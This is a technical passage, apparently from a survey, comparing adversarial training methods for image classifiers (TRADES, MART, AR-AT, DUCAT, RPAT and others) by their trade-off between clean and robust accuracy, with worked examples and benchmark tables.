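Only the first term uses the label. The second compares the network's prediction on the clean input with its prediction under attack, and the constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Zhang and colleagues used these two terms to prove an upper bound on how far a model's robust error can exceed the lowest possible clean error. They also proved that no better bound of this kind holds for every data distribution. This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that the bound is close for photographs. The two sides of the inequality differed by less than 0.007 when models had to tell handwritten 1s from 3s, but that task was so easy that robust accuracy exceeded 99%.

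The proof covers two classes. For more than two, Zhang and colleagues replaced φ with cross-entropy as a heuristic and moved λ outside as a weight of 1/λ, which is β. In its usual form, the TRADES loss is

CE(p(x), y) + β · max over x′ within ε of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)),

where p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for x. CE is the cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

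KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ)

It is zero when the two predictions are identical. Training repeats four steps for each batch of images:

1. Add a tiny amount of random noise to each image. At the original image the disagreement is zero, its minimum, so the gradient there is zero and the attack would have no direction to follow.
2. Take a fixed number of projected gradient steps, ten on CIFAR-10, that increase the disagreement between p(x) and p(x′). Ordinary adversarial training would increase the loss on the correct label instead.
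3. Add the clean cross-entropy to β times the disagreement.
4. Update the weights to reduce the sum. The gradient passes through both the clean prediction and the attacked one.

### What raising β does

For an image of the first of two classes, a network might predict (0.9, 0.1) on the clean image and (0.6, 0.4) under attack. The cross-entropy on the clean image is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105. The KL term is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.226. At β = 6, the penalty is 1.36, about thirteen times the cross-entropy, although both predictions are correct.

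The network can reduce this penalty by improving its attacked prediction, but also by becoming less confident on the clean image. The second row of the table shows the loss if clean confidence falls to 0.7 and the attacked prediction stays the same.

| Clean prediction | Attacked prediction | Cross-entropy | KL | Loss at β = 1 | Loss at β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.105 | 0.226 | 0.332 | 1.463 |
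| (0.7, 0.3) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.357 | 0.022 | 0.378 | 0.486 |

The less confident prediction has a slightly higher loss at β = 1, but at β = 6 it cuts the loss by two thirds without making the image any harder to attack. The image is still correctly classified at 0.7, but an image that started nearer the boundary might be misclassified. As β grows without limit, the best solution is a network that gives the same prediction for every input, so its clean and attacked predictions always agree, but it is useless as a classifier.

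Zhang and colleagues measured the effect with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, without extra data, at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255) and under a 20-step PGD attack:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The trade-off is most favourable at low values of β. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raises robust accuracy by only 6.0. Within that range, the step from 4 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points and raises robust accuracy by 0.4.

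By the break-even formula from the previous section, lowering β from 5 to 4 improves average accuracy unless attackers alter more than 75% of inputs, while lowering it from 2 to 1 helps only if they alter fewer than 34%. If half of all inputs are attacked, β = 2 and β = 3 tie for the best average. In practice, one would train at three or four values of β, measure each model's clean accuracy and its accuracy under AutoAttack on a validation set, discard any model that another beats on both, and apply the formula to the rest.

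β has to be tuned again when the training recipe changes. In the sweep with a million generated images shown earlier, raising β from 2 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points, compared with 3.5 points here. The common default of β = 6 comes from the 2019 experiments, so it is a poor guide to the best setting with generated images.

In those experiments, a WideResNet-34-10 reached 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust accuracy at β = 6. At β = 1 it reached 88.64% and 49.14%, better on both measures than the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, which had 87.30% and 47.04% under the same kind of attack. An entry based on TRADES won the robustness track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, out of about 2,000 submissions. TRADES is still more robust than ordinary adversarial training under AutoAttack, but robust accuracy is lower for both methods. Waseda, Chang and Echizen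 (2024) retrained the same architecture for *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*. TRADES had 84.33% clean and 51.75% AutoAttack accuracy, and adversarial training had 86.06% and 46.26%.

### Images the network already gets wrong

The TRADES penalty does not use the label, so it makes wrong predictions stable as well as right ones. It also applies the same weight to every image. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) asked whether misclassified images should be treated differently.

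They first trained a small network adversarially on CIFAR-10 until it classified 87% of the training images correctly. They then took the 13% it got wrong and an equally large set that it got right, and retrained the network several times, each time changing how one of the two sets was used in training. Leaving the misclassified images unattacked lowered robust accuracy sharply, but leaving the correctly classified images unattacked hardly changed it. Using a weak one-step attack on the misclassified images had almost no effect, while using it on the correctly classified images did some harm. Adding a KL penalty helped on either set, but more on the misclassified images.

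Their method, MART (misclassification aware adversarial training), therefore gives the KL penalty a different weight for each image:

BCE(p(x′), y) + w · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) · (1 − p_y(x))

Here p_y(x) is the probability of the correct class on the clean image, and w is a constant, usually 5 or 6. The penalty has a tenth of its full weight when p_y(x) is 0.9 and four fifths when it is 0.2. BCE, or boosted cross-entropy, is the usual loss on the attacked image plus a term that grows with the probability of the most likely wrong class. In the worked example, BCE is −ln 0.6 − ln(1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.02 and the KL part, at w = 5, is only 0.11, so the classification term now dominates.

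In ablations, which changed one component at a time, robust accuracy fell after removing the KL term, removing the weight 1 − p_y(x), or replacing the boosted loss with ordinary cross-entropy. The KL term mattered most late in training, when it limited robust overfitting.

On a ResNet-18, MART reached 55.57% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 50.25% for TRADES, and both had clean accuracy of about 83%. MART also passed Wang and colleagues' checks for gradient masking, in which a model looks robust because its gradients mislead the attack. Stronger attacks did more damage than weaker ones, attacks with full access to the model did more damage than attacks prepared on another network, and a gradient-free attack did no better than PGD.

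MART was more than five points more robust than TRADES under PGD, but 0.7 points less robust under AutoAttack. In the AutoAttack comparison by Waseda and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained with MART had 82.15% clean and 47.83% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 81.25% and 48.54% for TRADES. The models came from separate training runs with different settings, which could explain a small part of the change, but the larger WideResNet-34-10 showed the same pattern. However, MART was 2.4 points more robust than TRADES on CIFAR-100 with the ResNet-18. On Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, its clean accuracy was 4.9 points higher and its robust accuracy 5.9 points higher.

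MART also tends to lose clean accuracy when extra data is available. Using 500,000 unlabelled images, Wang and colleagues measured 86.30% clean accuracy and 65.04% robust accuracy under PGD for MART, compared with 89.70% and 63.10% for TRADES with the same images. The evidence that MART reduces the loss of clean accuracy is weak. The next section discusses a competing interpretation of its finding about misclassified images, that hard images need a smaller attack budget.

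### Which prediction the penalty changes

A KL penalty can bring two predictions together by moving either one. Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, separated the two effects. Write oₖ for the network's raw score for class k on the clean image, before it converts scores to probabilities, and o′ₖ for the score under attack. The KL penalty has the same gradient as the sum of two simpler losses:

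- a weighted squared error, ½ Σ pⱼpₖ [(oⱼ − oₖ) − (o′ⱼ − o′ₖ)]², summed over pairs of classes, which changes only the clean scores;
- a cross-entropy, −Σ pₖ ln p′ₖ, which uses the clean prediction as a soft label and changes only the attacked scores.

When taking these gradients, one treats the clean probabilities pⱼ and pₖ as constants.

In the worked example, the gap between the two clean scores is ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20, and the gap between the attacked scores is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The squared error lowers the clean score of the correct class with a gradient of 0.9 × 0.1 × (2.20 − 0.41) ≈ 0.16, and the cross-entropy part raises its attacked score with a gradient of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.30. At β = 6, the downward gradient on the clean score is 0.97, while the ordinary classification loss raises that score with a gradient of only 0.10. The update is a compromise because one set of weights produces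 both predictions, but a large part of the penalty directly reduces confidence in clean predictions.

Cui and colleagues changed the squared error so that it adjusts the attacked scores as well as the clean ones. They also replaced the weights pⱼpₖ, which come from a single image, with values based on averages over the class. Single-image weights can be misleading when the network misclassifies the image, and they shrink towards zero when the network is very confident, since 0.99 × 0.01 is about 0.01. *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, a later version by the same team, makes the weights vary more smoothly, because classes with very high predicted probabilities had slowed training.

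This is the modified TRADES penalty whose gains shrank in the comparison by Huang and colleagues. With 20 million generated images, it raised robust accuracy by 0.44 points, slightly more than chance would usually produce between two runs, but clean accuracy fell. The modified penalty is therefore of little use for recovering clean accuracy when the training recipe is already strong.

### Stopping the clean prediction from moving

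Waseda and colleagues took the more direct approach of removing the gradient on the clean side. Their method, asymmetric representation-regularized adversarial training (AR-AT), compares internal features instead of final predictions. Let z be the network's features for the clean image and z′ its features for the attacked one. A symmetric penalty on the distance between them moves z′ towards z, which repairs the attacked features, but it also moves z towards z′, which damages the clean ones.

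A stop-gradient prevents the second effect by treating z as a fixed target during the weight update, so the penalty can only be reduced by changing z′. The clean features still change, but only through the classification losses and the shared weights.

The second problem is with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales a network's internal values using their mean and variance over a batch of images. Clean and attacked images produce different means and variances, so when a batch contains both, the layer uses a mixture that suits neither. AR-AT keeps two sets of these layers during training, one for clean images and one for attacked images, and shares all other weights. After training, it uses the set for attacked images on every input, so there is no need to detect which inputs have been attacked.

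These layers have a large effect. A trained ResNet-18 had 87.93% clean accuracy and 52.13% robust accuracy under PGD with the attacked-image set. Switching to the clean-image set, with every other weight unchanged, raised clean accuracy to 92.84% but lowered robust accuracy to 1.98%.

The table shows what each change did on CIFAR-10, starting from a symmetric penalty and measuring robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

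| Changes to the symmetric penalty | ResNet-18, clean / robust | WideResNet-34-10, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.93% / 46.50% | 86.25% / 41.17% |
| Stop-gradient | 82.47% / 45.21% | 86.60% / 42.04% |
| Separate normalisation | 84.35% / 47.96% | 87.13% / 47.31% |
| Both | 85.51% / 49.30% | 88.27% / 47.98% |

Stop-gradient alone made the smaller network slightly worse on both measures, even though it reduced gradient conflict as intended. The average cosine similarity between the gradients of the penalty and the classification losses rose from 0.06 to 0.68, where 1 means the gradients point the same way, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means they conflict. Waseda and colleagues suggest that a one-sided penalty lets clean and attacked features drift further apart, which makes shared normalisation layers work even less well. The results fit this explanation, because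 stop-gradient helped both networks once clean and attacked images had separate normalisation layers. Gradient projection, covered in a later section, deals with conflict by altering the update.

The model's improvement did not come from greater stability either. Clean and attacked features had a cosine similarity of 0.9985 with the symmetric penalty, compared with 0.9693 under TRADES and 0.9450 under the finished AR-AT. The symmetric penalty made the features stable partly by making them less useful for telling classes apart.

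The finished method also uses a small additional network to predict the clean features from the attacked ones, which makes training steadier. It applies the penalty to several layers near the end of the main network. It uses the previous epoch's clean training accuracy to set the balance between the clean and attacked classification losses, so attacked images count more as the network improves on clean ones.

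The same ideas work on TRADES. On a ResNet-18, a version with stop-gradient and separate normalisation had 85.62% clean and 48.58% AutoAttack accuracy, against 81.25% and 48.54% for the original. Lowering β would probably not match this. In the 2019 sweep, lowering β from 5 to 2 raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but reduced robust accuracy under PGD by 2.4 points. The modified version also included a classification loss on attacked images, which TRADES does not have, so stop-gradient and separate normalisation may not account for the whole gain. However, removing either of them lowered clean accuracy by at least 3.5 points and raised robust accuracy by at most 1.4.

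Full AR-AT gives larger differences. These are AutoAttack results for a WideResNet-34-10 without extra data:

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean / robust | CIFAR-100, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.06% / 46.26% | 59.83% / 23.94% |
| TRADES | 84.33% / 51.75% | 57.61% / 26.88% |
| MART | 86.10% / 49.11% | 57.75% / 24.89% |
| AR-AT | 90.89% / 50.77% | 72.51% / 24.18% |
| AR-AT with weight averaging | 90.06% / 54.03% | 72.37% / 27.31% |

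Weight averaging combines the network's weights from several points in training. Without it, AR-AT is less robust than TRADES on both datasets, though far more accurate on clean images. With it, AR-AT is both more robust and more accurate on clean images, but the TRADES baseline did not use the same averaging.

A fairer comparison uses a stronger baseline at several trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy. TRADES-AWP combines TRADES with small adversarial changes to the network's weights during training. On CIFAR-10, with robustness tested at ε = 8/255, TRADES-AWP trained at 5/255 had 87.76% clean and 52.63% robust accuracy, while AR-AT trained at 9/255 had 89.83% and 52.60%. At nearly equal robustness, AR-AT's clean accuracy is 2.1 points higher, which is about a third of the 6.6-point difference between AR-AT and TRADES in the table.

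Tuning is a harder explanation to support on CIFAR-100, where AR-AT's clean accuracy is almost 15 points above TRADES's. The closest competitors there use a second network. LBGAT, for example, trains a robust network to match a standard network's clean predictions. Using two networks also prevents attacked images from distorting the target prediction and gives each network its own normalisation layers, which Waseda and colleagues argue is why such methods work. Their modified TRADES supports this argument because, with only one network, it came close to LBGAT's 85.50% clean and 49.26% robust accuracy on the ResNet-18.

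None of these experiments used generated images, so the gain with a modern training recipe is unknown. Separate batch normalisation has no direct equivalent in most vision transformers, which normalise each image on its own. This is a serious limit because transformers are now among the most accurate robust models. Stop-gradient does not depend on the type of normalisation and would be simple to test on transformers.

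### Starting from a pretrained network

Many users have only a few thousand labelled images, and they adapt a pretrained network instead of training one from scratch. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared TRADES with ordinary adversarial training in this setting, called robust fine-tuning. The study covered 40 pretrained networks with 5 to 90 million weights and six datasets with roughly 1,000 to 7,000 training images each. It fine-tuned the networks in three ways: updating all weights for 50 epochs, updating all weights for 5 epochs, and training only the final layer for 50 epochs. It then tested each model on clean images, on images altered by three kinds of AutoAttack with different limits on the change, and on images with common damage such as blur and noise.

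TRADES did better overall, and the nine highest-ranked combinations after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning all used it. Its advantage grew with network size and was clear for convolutional networks and for hybrids of convolution and attention, but networks based on attention alone did about equally well with either loss. The best model, a large convolutional network called ConvNeXt-Base, averaged 66% accuracy across all datasets and tests.

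Shorter or more limited fine-tuning gave less consistent results. After 5 epochs, the top-ranked model was trained with TRADES, but the next two were trained with ordinary adversarial training. When only the final layer was trained, the top-ranked model used adversarial training. In both settings, the top three networks had been adversarially pretrained, so the starting network seems to matter more than the loss when there is little computing power for fine-tuning.

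The study also recommends changing the loss between robust pretraining and fine-tuning, because the best robustly pretrained model had switched losses on five of the six datasets. However, all the robust networks had been pretrained with ordinary adversarial training, so switching always meant fine-tuning with TRADES, and the result could simply reflect the general advantage of TRADES. It could also be due to chance, since a fair coin would land heads at least five times in six tosses about 11% of the time.

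The rankings are only indirect evidence about the loss of clean accuracy, because they combine clean accuracy with four kinds of robustness. TRADES could therefore come first while losing clean accuracy. The study also fixed β at 1 so that TRADES would not have a setting to tune that its rival lacked. This makes the comparison of losses fairer, but the study did not measure how much a user would gain by adjusting β. It used the same attack for both losses, which raised the loss on the correct label, whereas the original TRADES attack raises the disagreement between clean and attacked predictions. The results still make TRADES at β = 1 a sensible first choice for full fine-tuning of a convolutional or hybrid network, although it needs more memory because training has to store the calculations for both the clean and the attacked image.

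### The same trade-off in language models

Training a language model to resist malicious prompts can make it less helpful or lead it to refuse harmless requests, much as a robust image classifier loses clean accuracy. Developers can combine an adversarial term, which makes harmful answers less likely under attack, with a utility term that keeps answers to ordinary requests close to those of the original model. If the utility term is a KL divergence, a theorem in *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) limits how much the model's behaviour can change. When the divergence between two distributions over whole answers is D, the probability of any event, such as a refusal, differs between them by at most √(D/2). For a given harmless request, D = 0.02 would allow the refusal rate to rise by at most 10 percentage points. D adds up over the answer, so 200 tokens (words or parts of words) with an average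 divergence of 0.0001 each reach that value. In the two-class example above, a KL of 0.226 allows a change of up to 0.34, and the actual change was 0.30. The bound requires the full divergence, but a training program may group possible next tokens together to save computation. Grouping can hide differences, so a small penalty measured this way does not guarantee a small change in behaviour.

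## Adjusting attack strength and targets for individual examples

MART gives extra weight to images that the network misclassifies. Other researchers have concluded almost the opposite, that adversarial training is already too strict with difficult images. It gives every image the same budget and a hard label, which assigns one class a probability of 1. If a picture of a cat lies close to the network's boundary with "dog", training moves the boundary until everything within ε of the picture counts as a cat, which may leave some dogs on the wrong side. Over thousands of images, such adjustments can produce a complicated boundary that fits the training set but misclassifies new pictures. Photographs of different classes usually lie more than 2ε apart, so the conflict probably comes from the learned boundary and not from the images.

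The remedies weaken the attack on some images, change the label, or control how the network's scores respond to a change in the input.

### Weaker attacks on difficult images

Suppose a network's score for "cat" exceeds its score for "dog" by 1.6 on a clean cat picture, and an attack lowers this gap by 0.5 for every 1/255 of budget. The prediction changes to "dog" once the budget exceeds 3.2/255. At the full budget of 8/255, the gap is −2.4. With only these two classes, the cross-entropy rises from 0.18 on the clean picture to ln(1 + e^2.4) ≈ 2.49.

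Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance Adaptive Adversarial Training*, gave each training image i its own budget εᵢ. The objective is the usual one with εᵢ in place of ε. The budgets change during training, by a small step s:

1. Attack the image at εᵢ + s. If the network still classifies it correctly, raise the budget to εᵢ + s.
2. If not, attack it at εᵢ. If the network gets this right, leave the budget alone.
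3. If the network gets this wrong too, lower the budget to εᵢ − s.

With εᵢ at 3/255 and s at 1/255, the model misclassifies the cat image under attack at 4/255 but classifies it correctly at 3/255, so the image's budget stays at 3/255. Its loss is 0.64 instead of 2.49, and it shifts the decision boundary much less. If later training moves the boundary away from the image, the budget grows. The full method also smooths each budget over time. Balaji and colleagues reported higher clean accuracy for a small loss of robustness, but their tests predate AutoAttack. The extra attacks also slow training.

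*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced friendly adversarial training, which needs no stored budgets. It runs PGD but stops at the first wrong prediction or a few steps later. With steps of 2/255, the attack on the cat stops at 4/255, where the loss is 0.91. If the model never misclassifies an image during the attack, PGD runs all its steps.

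*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares published results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It lists friendly training at 87.97% clean accuracy and 43.90% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 82.92% and 46.74% for the paper's own adversarially trained baseline. Friendly training therefore gains 5.1 points of clean accuracy and loses 2.8 points of robust accuracy, which improves average accuracy unless attackers alter more than 64% of inputs. It also looks better than lowering β in TRADES, although the training recipes differed. At β = 0.4, the 2019 sweep gave about the same clean accuracy but only 41.50% robust accuracy, even under a weaker attack.

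Setting a separate attack budget for each image does not guarantee a good trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. MMA adapts the budget to estimate and enlarge each image's distance from the decision boundary, but in the same list it has 85.50% clean accuracy and only 37.20% robust accuracy.

### Raising the budget during fine-tuning

Using strong attacks too early in training can also do harm. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) used adversarial training to adapt ordinary pretrained networks to new tasks. At a fixed perturbation budget of 4/255, a Swin transformer took about 10 epochs to begin learning Caltech, a dataset of varied objects. It took about 25 epochs for car models and more than 30 for aircraft variants. Training lasted 50 epochs, and the longer the delay, the lower the final clean accuracy.

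Their remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, gives all images the same budget but changes it over time. For a target budget ε, the budget in epoch t is

- 0 when t < T₁,
- ε · (t − T₁)/(T₂ − T₁) when T₁ ≤ t < T₂,
- ε when t ≥ T₂.

With T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37, the network first learns the task on clean images. By epoch 22, the budget reaches 40% of its target.

The table compares a fixed budget with the schedule. Robust accuracy here comes from a 10-step APGD attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack. Expected robustness is the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target.

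| Network, task and target budget | Training budget | Clean | Robust | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, aircraft, 4/255 | Fixed | 7.70% | 4.80% | 6.11% |
| | Scheduled | 73.80% | 32.00% | 53.75% |
| Swin, Caltech, 4/255 | Fixed | 79.97% | 57.16% | 69.19% |
| | Scheduled | 85.43% | 56.39% | 72.04% |
| Robustly pretrained ConvNeXt, aircraft, 8/255 | Fixed | 74.70% | 48.00% | 62.22% |
| | Scheduled | 78.00% | 36.50% | 57.07% |

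The schedule raised clean accuracy and expected robustness in all 30 combinations of six ordinary pretrained networks and five tasks, at both 4/255 and 8/255. Robust accuracy at the full budget was lower than with fixed-budget training in nine of the 30 cases at 4/255 and in three at 8/255. The schedule is most useful when fixed-budget training would otherwise fail. With a robustly pretrained network, it can greatly reduce robustness while only slightly improving clean accuracy.

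The ablations suggest that the order of the attacks matters. Switching directly from zero to the full budget made accuracy collapse, often permanently. Drawing a random budget for each epoch also failed on the harder tasks, probably because strong attacks could still come early. Raising the budget steadily over all 50 epochs did nearly as well as the full schedule.

Expected robustness is defined as

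(1/ε) ∫₀^ε Acc(u) du,

where Acc(u) is accuracy under attack at budget u. In practice, one measures accuracy at several budgets and joins the points with straight lines. For example, the ResNet-18 baseline from Wang and colleagues has 82.92% accuracy on clean images, 71.43% at 2/255, 63.90% at 4/255 and 46.74% at 8/255, which gives an expected robustness of 63.9%. Their TRADES model has 79.67%, 68.59%, 62.09% and 47.62%, which gives 62.3%. TRADES is more robust at the full budget, but ordinary adversarial training has the higher average.

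This average suits an operator who expects attacks of every size to be equally common. But attackers who know the budget have little reason to use less than all of it, and most deployed systems receive mainly clean inputs. Ngnawé and colleagues note that other weightings are possible, so an operator can give more weight to clean inputs and full-budget attacks.

### Changing the label

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) kept the full attack but limited how far it moves the boundary. In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, they argued that adversarial training pushes the boundary much further than the budget requires in some directions. Their method, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds a third image to the TRADES loss. If r is the attack's change to the clean image x, the helper image is x + 2r, and the loss is

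CE(p(x), y) + β · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + r)) + w · CE(p(x + 2r), ỹ),

where w is a weight and ỹ is the class that a separately trained standard model predicts for x + r. For the cat, the TRADES terms favour "cat" out to 8/255. If the standard model calls the attacked picture a dog, the new term favours "dog" at 16/255. The boundary then has to lie between the two, so it can't move out indefinitely.

Wang and colleagues list HAT at 84.90% clean and 49.08% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their own TRADES model has 79.67% and 47.62%, so HAT is better on both measures, though again the training recipes differ. On CIFAR-100, however, a published HAT result has higher clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy (59.19% and 23.75%) than an adversarially trained ResNet-18 (56.56% and 25.02%). The helper image may therefore partly just trade robustness for clean accuracy.

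SCORE, or self-consistent robust error, changes the definition of a correct answer under attack. Pang and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*. Let P(x) be the true class probabilities for an image x and p(x) the network's prediction. The usual robust error compares the prediction under attack with the truth for the clean image:

average of [ max over x′ within ε of KL(P(x) ‖ p(x′)) ]

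SCORE replaces P(x) with P(x′), the true label distribution for the altered image. Suppose an image shows a cat with probability 0.9, and a permitted change lowers the true probability to 0.7. A network that predicts both values exactly has a SCORE of zero. The usual definition penalises the same network despite its perfect predictions, giving it an error of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.12.

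Nobody knows P(x′) for a real photograph, so Pang and colleagues minimised SCORE indirectly. They replaced the KL divergence with distance measures that let them bound SCORE using the clean image's label. The definition removes the conflict between accuracy and robustness in theory, but AutoAttack still counts a prediction as wrong if it differs from the original label, so a model could be perfect by SCORE and still lose robust accuracy. The SCORE models on the leaderboard were also trained on generated images, so their results are not comparable with the ResNet-18 figures here.

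### Dummy classes that hide the attack

Wang and colleagues went further and gave attacked images their own labels. They had compared models trained with four kinds of adversarial training and found that, for more than 80% of CIFAR-10 test images, either all four models withstood the attack or none did. They concluded that it may be too strict to require the clean and attacked versions of an image to share a class. The overlap could also arise because some images are hard for any model with the same architecture and training data.

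Their method, DUCAT (dummy classes-based adversarial training), doubles the number of outputs. Each real class y has a dummy partner y*, so CIFAR-10 has 20 outputs instead of ten. The loss is

½ · [¾ · CE(p(x), y) + ¼ · CE(p(x), y*)] + ½ · CE(p(x′), y*).

Training moves the prediction for the clean cat image mainly towards "cat", with a quarter of the label on "dummy cat", and moves the prediction for the attacked image towards "dummy cat". To classify an image, the system picks the class with the highest of the 20 scores and converts any dummy class to its real partner. Splitting the label matters because a version that assigned clean images entirely to real classes and attacked images entirely to dummy classes did very well under PGD, but its accuracy collapsed under AutoAttack.

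With the split label, DUCAT had 88.81% clean accuracy and 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. These would be gains of 5.9 and 11.9 points over the adversarially trained baseline, with a small amount of extra training computation.

*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduced an attack designed for DUCAT, and the gain in robustness disappeared. AutoAttack looks for any class whose score exceeds that of the true class. On a DUCAT model, the easiest such class is usually the true class's dummy ("dummy cat" for "cat"), which the system converts back to the right answer. A successful attack must raise a different class's score above those of both the true class and its dummy. DAWA lowers both of these scores at once and puts more weight on whichever is higher.

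| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Clean | AutoAttack | DAWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with DUCAT | 88.81% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| MART with DUCAT | 80.65% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| Consistency training with DUCAT | 89.51% | 57.18% | 31.32% |

In only three steps, DAWA lowered DUCAT's accuracy more than the full AutoAttack did. DUCAT's accuracy under DAWA is about 29.5%, which is 17.2 points below the plain baseline's 46.74% under AutoAttack. DUCAT is therefore worth using only if attackers alter fewer than about 25% of inputs. Even at that rate, TRADES with a low β is probably better. At β = 0.4, its clean accuracy was 0.9 points lower than DUCAT's, but its accuracy under PGD was 41.50%, about 12 points higher than DUCAT's under DAWA. AutoAttack would be unlikely to remove that whole difference.

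Wang and colleagues assumed that an attacker with full access to the network would not know which dummy class belonged to which real one. This is weak protection, since an attacker could work out the pairs by checking how the network classifies attacked images of each class. Even in their own tests, DUCAT scored 70.23% when PGD aimed at a randomly chosen real class, below the plain baseline's 73.02%, although it beat the baseline under untargeted PGD.

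### Letting the scores change gradually

Two newer methods keep the ordinary classes. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, argue that adversarial training tries too hard to make the network's scores identical on clean and attacked images. Their method, RPAT (robust perception adversarial training), favours scores that change steadily as the attack gets stronger. Let z(x) be the list of scores and m the midpoint between x and x′. With the default settings, the loss is

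CE(p(x′), y) + w · MSE(2[z(m) − z(x)], 2[z(x′) − z(m)]),

where MSE is the mean squared difference. The two quantities are the rates of change over the first and second halves of the attack.

In the earlier example, the cat's lead over "dog" falls by 2.0 in each half of the budget, from 1.6 on the clean image to −0.4 at 4/255 and −2.4 at 8/255. The RPAT penalty is zero because the two falls are equal. RPAT would therefore train on this image at the full budget with a loss of 2.49, as ordinary adversarial training does, while instance-adaptive training would use 3/255 and a loss of 0.64. If the lead instead stayed at 1.6 up to 4/255 and then dropped to −2.4, with the drop shared equally between the two scores, the penalty before weighting would be 16. RPAT penalises sudden drops in the scores, but it does not weaken the attack on images near the boundary.

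The penalty is also zero if the scores do not change at all, so it allows them to change under attack but does not require it. It is best understood as a penalty on curvature, which is consistent with a theorem in the paper linking the objective to a vanishing second derivative along the attack.

RAAT (robust alignment adversarial training) combines a related penalty with weaker attacks on some images. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, first attack each image at a tenth of the usual budget, 0.8/255. If the prediction is wrong, they train on this weakly attacked image, and otherwise they use the full budget:

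CE(p(x″), y) if the weakly attacked image x″ is misclassified, and CE(p(x′), y) if not.

The cat in the example withstands 0.8/255, so it too gets the full attack. RAAT then adds a consistency term for images the network classifies correctly when clean. It makes two randomly cropped or flipped copies of the image, attacks both and blends the results. The prediction for this blend should match the same blend of the predictions for the two clean copies.

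Each of these results is the average of three runs with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Consistency training is an older method that matches predictions on two attacked copies of an image.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| Consistency training | 83.42% | 47.72% |
| RPAT | 83.20% | 48.00% |
| RPAT with consistency training | 84.12% | 48.98% |
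| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% |

RPAT and RAAT improve on adversarial training by less than a point of clean accuracy and little more than a point of robust accuracy. RAAT is 0.3 points more accurate and 0.2 points more robust than consistency training, but these differences are within the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, RAAT and consistency training have the same clean accuracy, 58.53%, and differ by 0.3 points in robust accuracy. Most of RAAT's advantage may therefore come from comparing altered copies of an image rather than from giving some images weaker attacks.

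RPAT's effect also depends on the method it modifies. Adding it to MART lowered clean accuracy from 77.93% to 75.44%. Adding it to ReBAT, a stronger method that averages the network's weights during training, raised clean accuracy from 85.25% to 86.76% on a WideResNet-34-10, but raised robust accuracy only from 54.78% to 54.97%. Neither study trained with generated images.

### Do hard images need more training or less?

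GAIRAT and MAIL put more weight on images near the boundary, on the reasonable assumption that these are the easiest to attack, but both perform poorly against AutoAttack. In Wang and Liu's comparison on a PreActResNet-18, GAIRAT has 78.70% clean and 37.70% robust accuracy, and MAIL has 79.50% and 39.60%. Ordinary adversarial training with weight averaging has 83.50% and 49.89%. These figures come from different papers and could therefore disagree by several points, but the gaps in robust accuracy are more than ten points. MMA, which adapts the attack to each image, has even lower robust accuracy, so using a weaker attack on hard images does not guarantee a good result either.

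Wang and Liu argued from a different kind of evidence that adversarial training learns hard images too well. They measured how far an attack moved the network's scores. In a standard model, the scores moved further on images where the attack succeeded than on images where it failed. In an adversarially trained model, they moved less. But a small movement does not mean that the network has learned an image well. An easy image that starts with a lead of 8 and loses 5 is still classified correctly. The cat starts with a lead of 1.6 and loses 4, so it is misclassified even though its scores moved less. Dividing the movement by the initial lead would be a fairer test. RPAT's accuracy gains do not establish whether hard images are learned too well, because its penalty applies to every image, not just the ones that fail.

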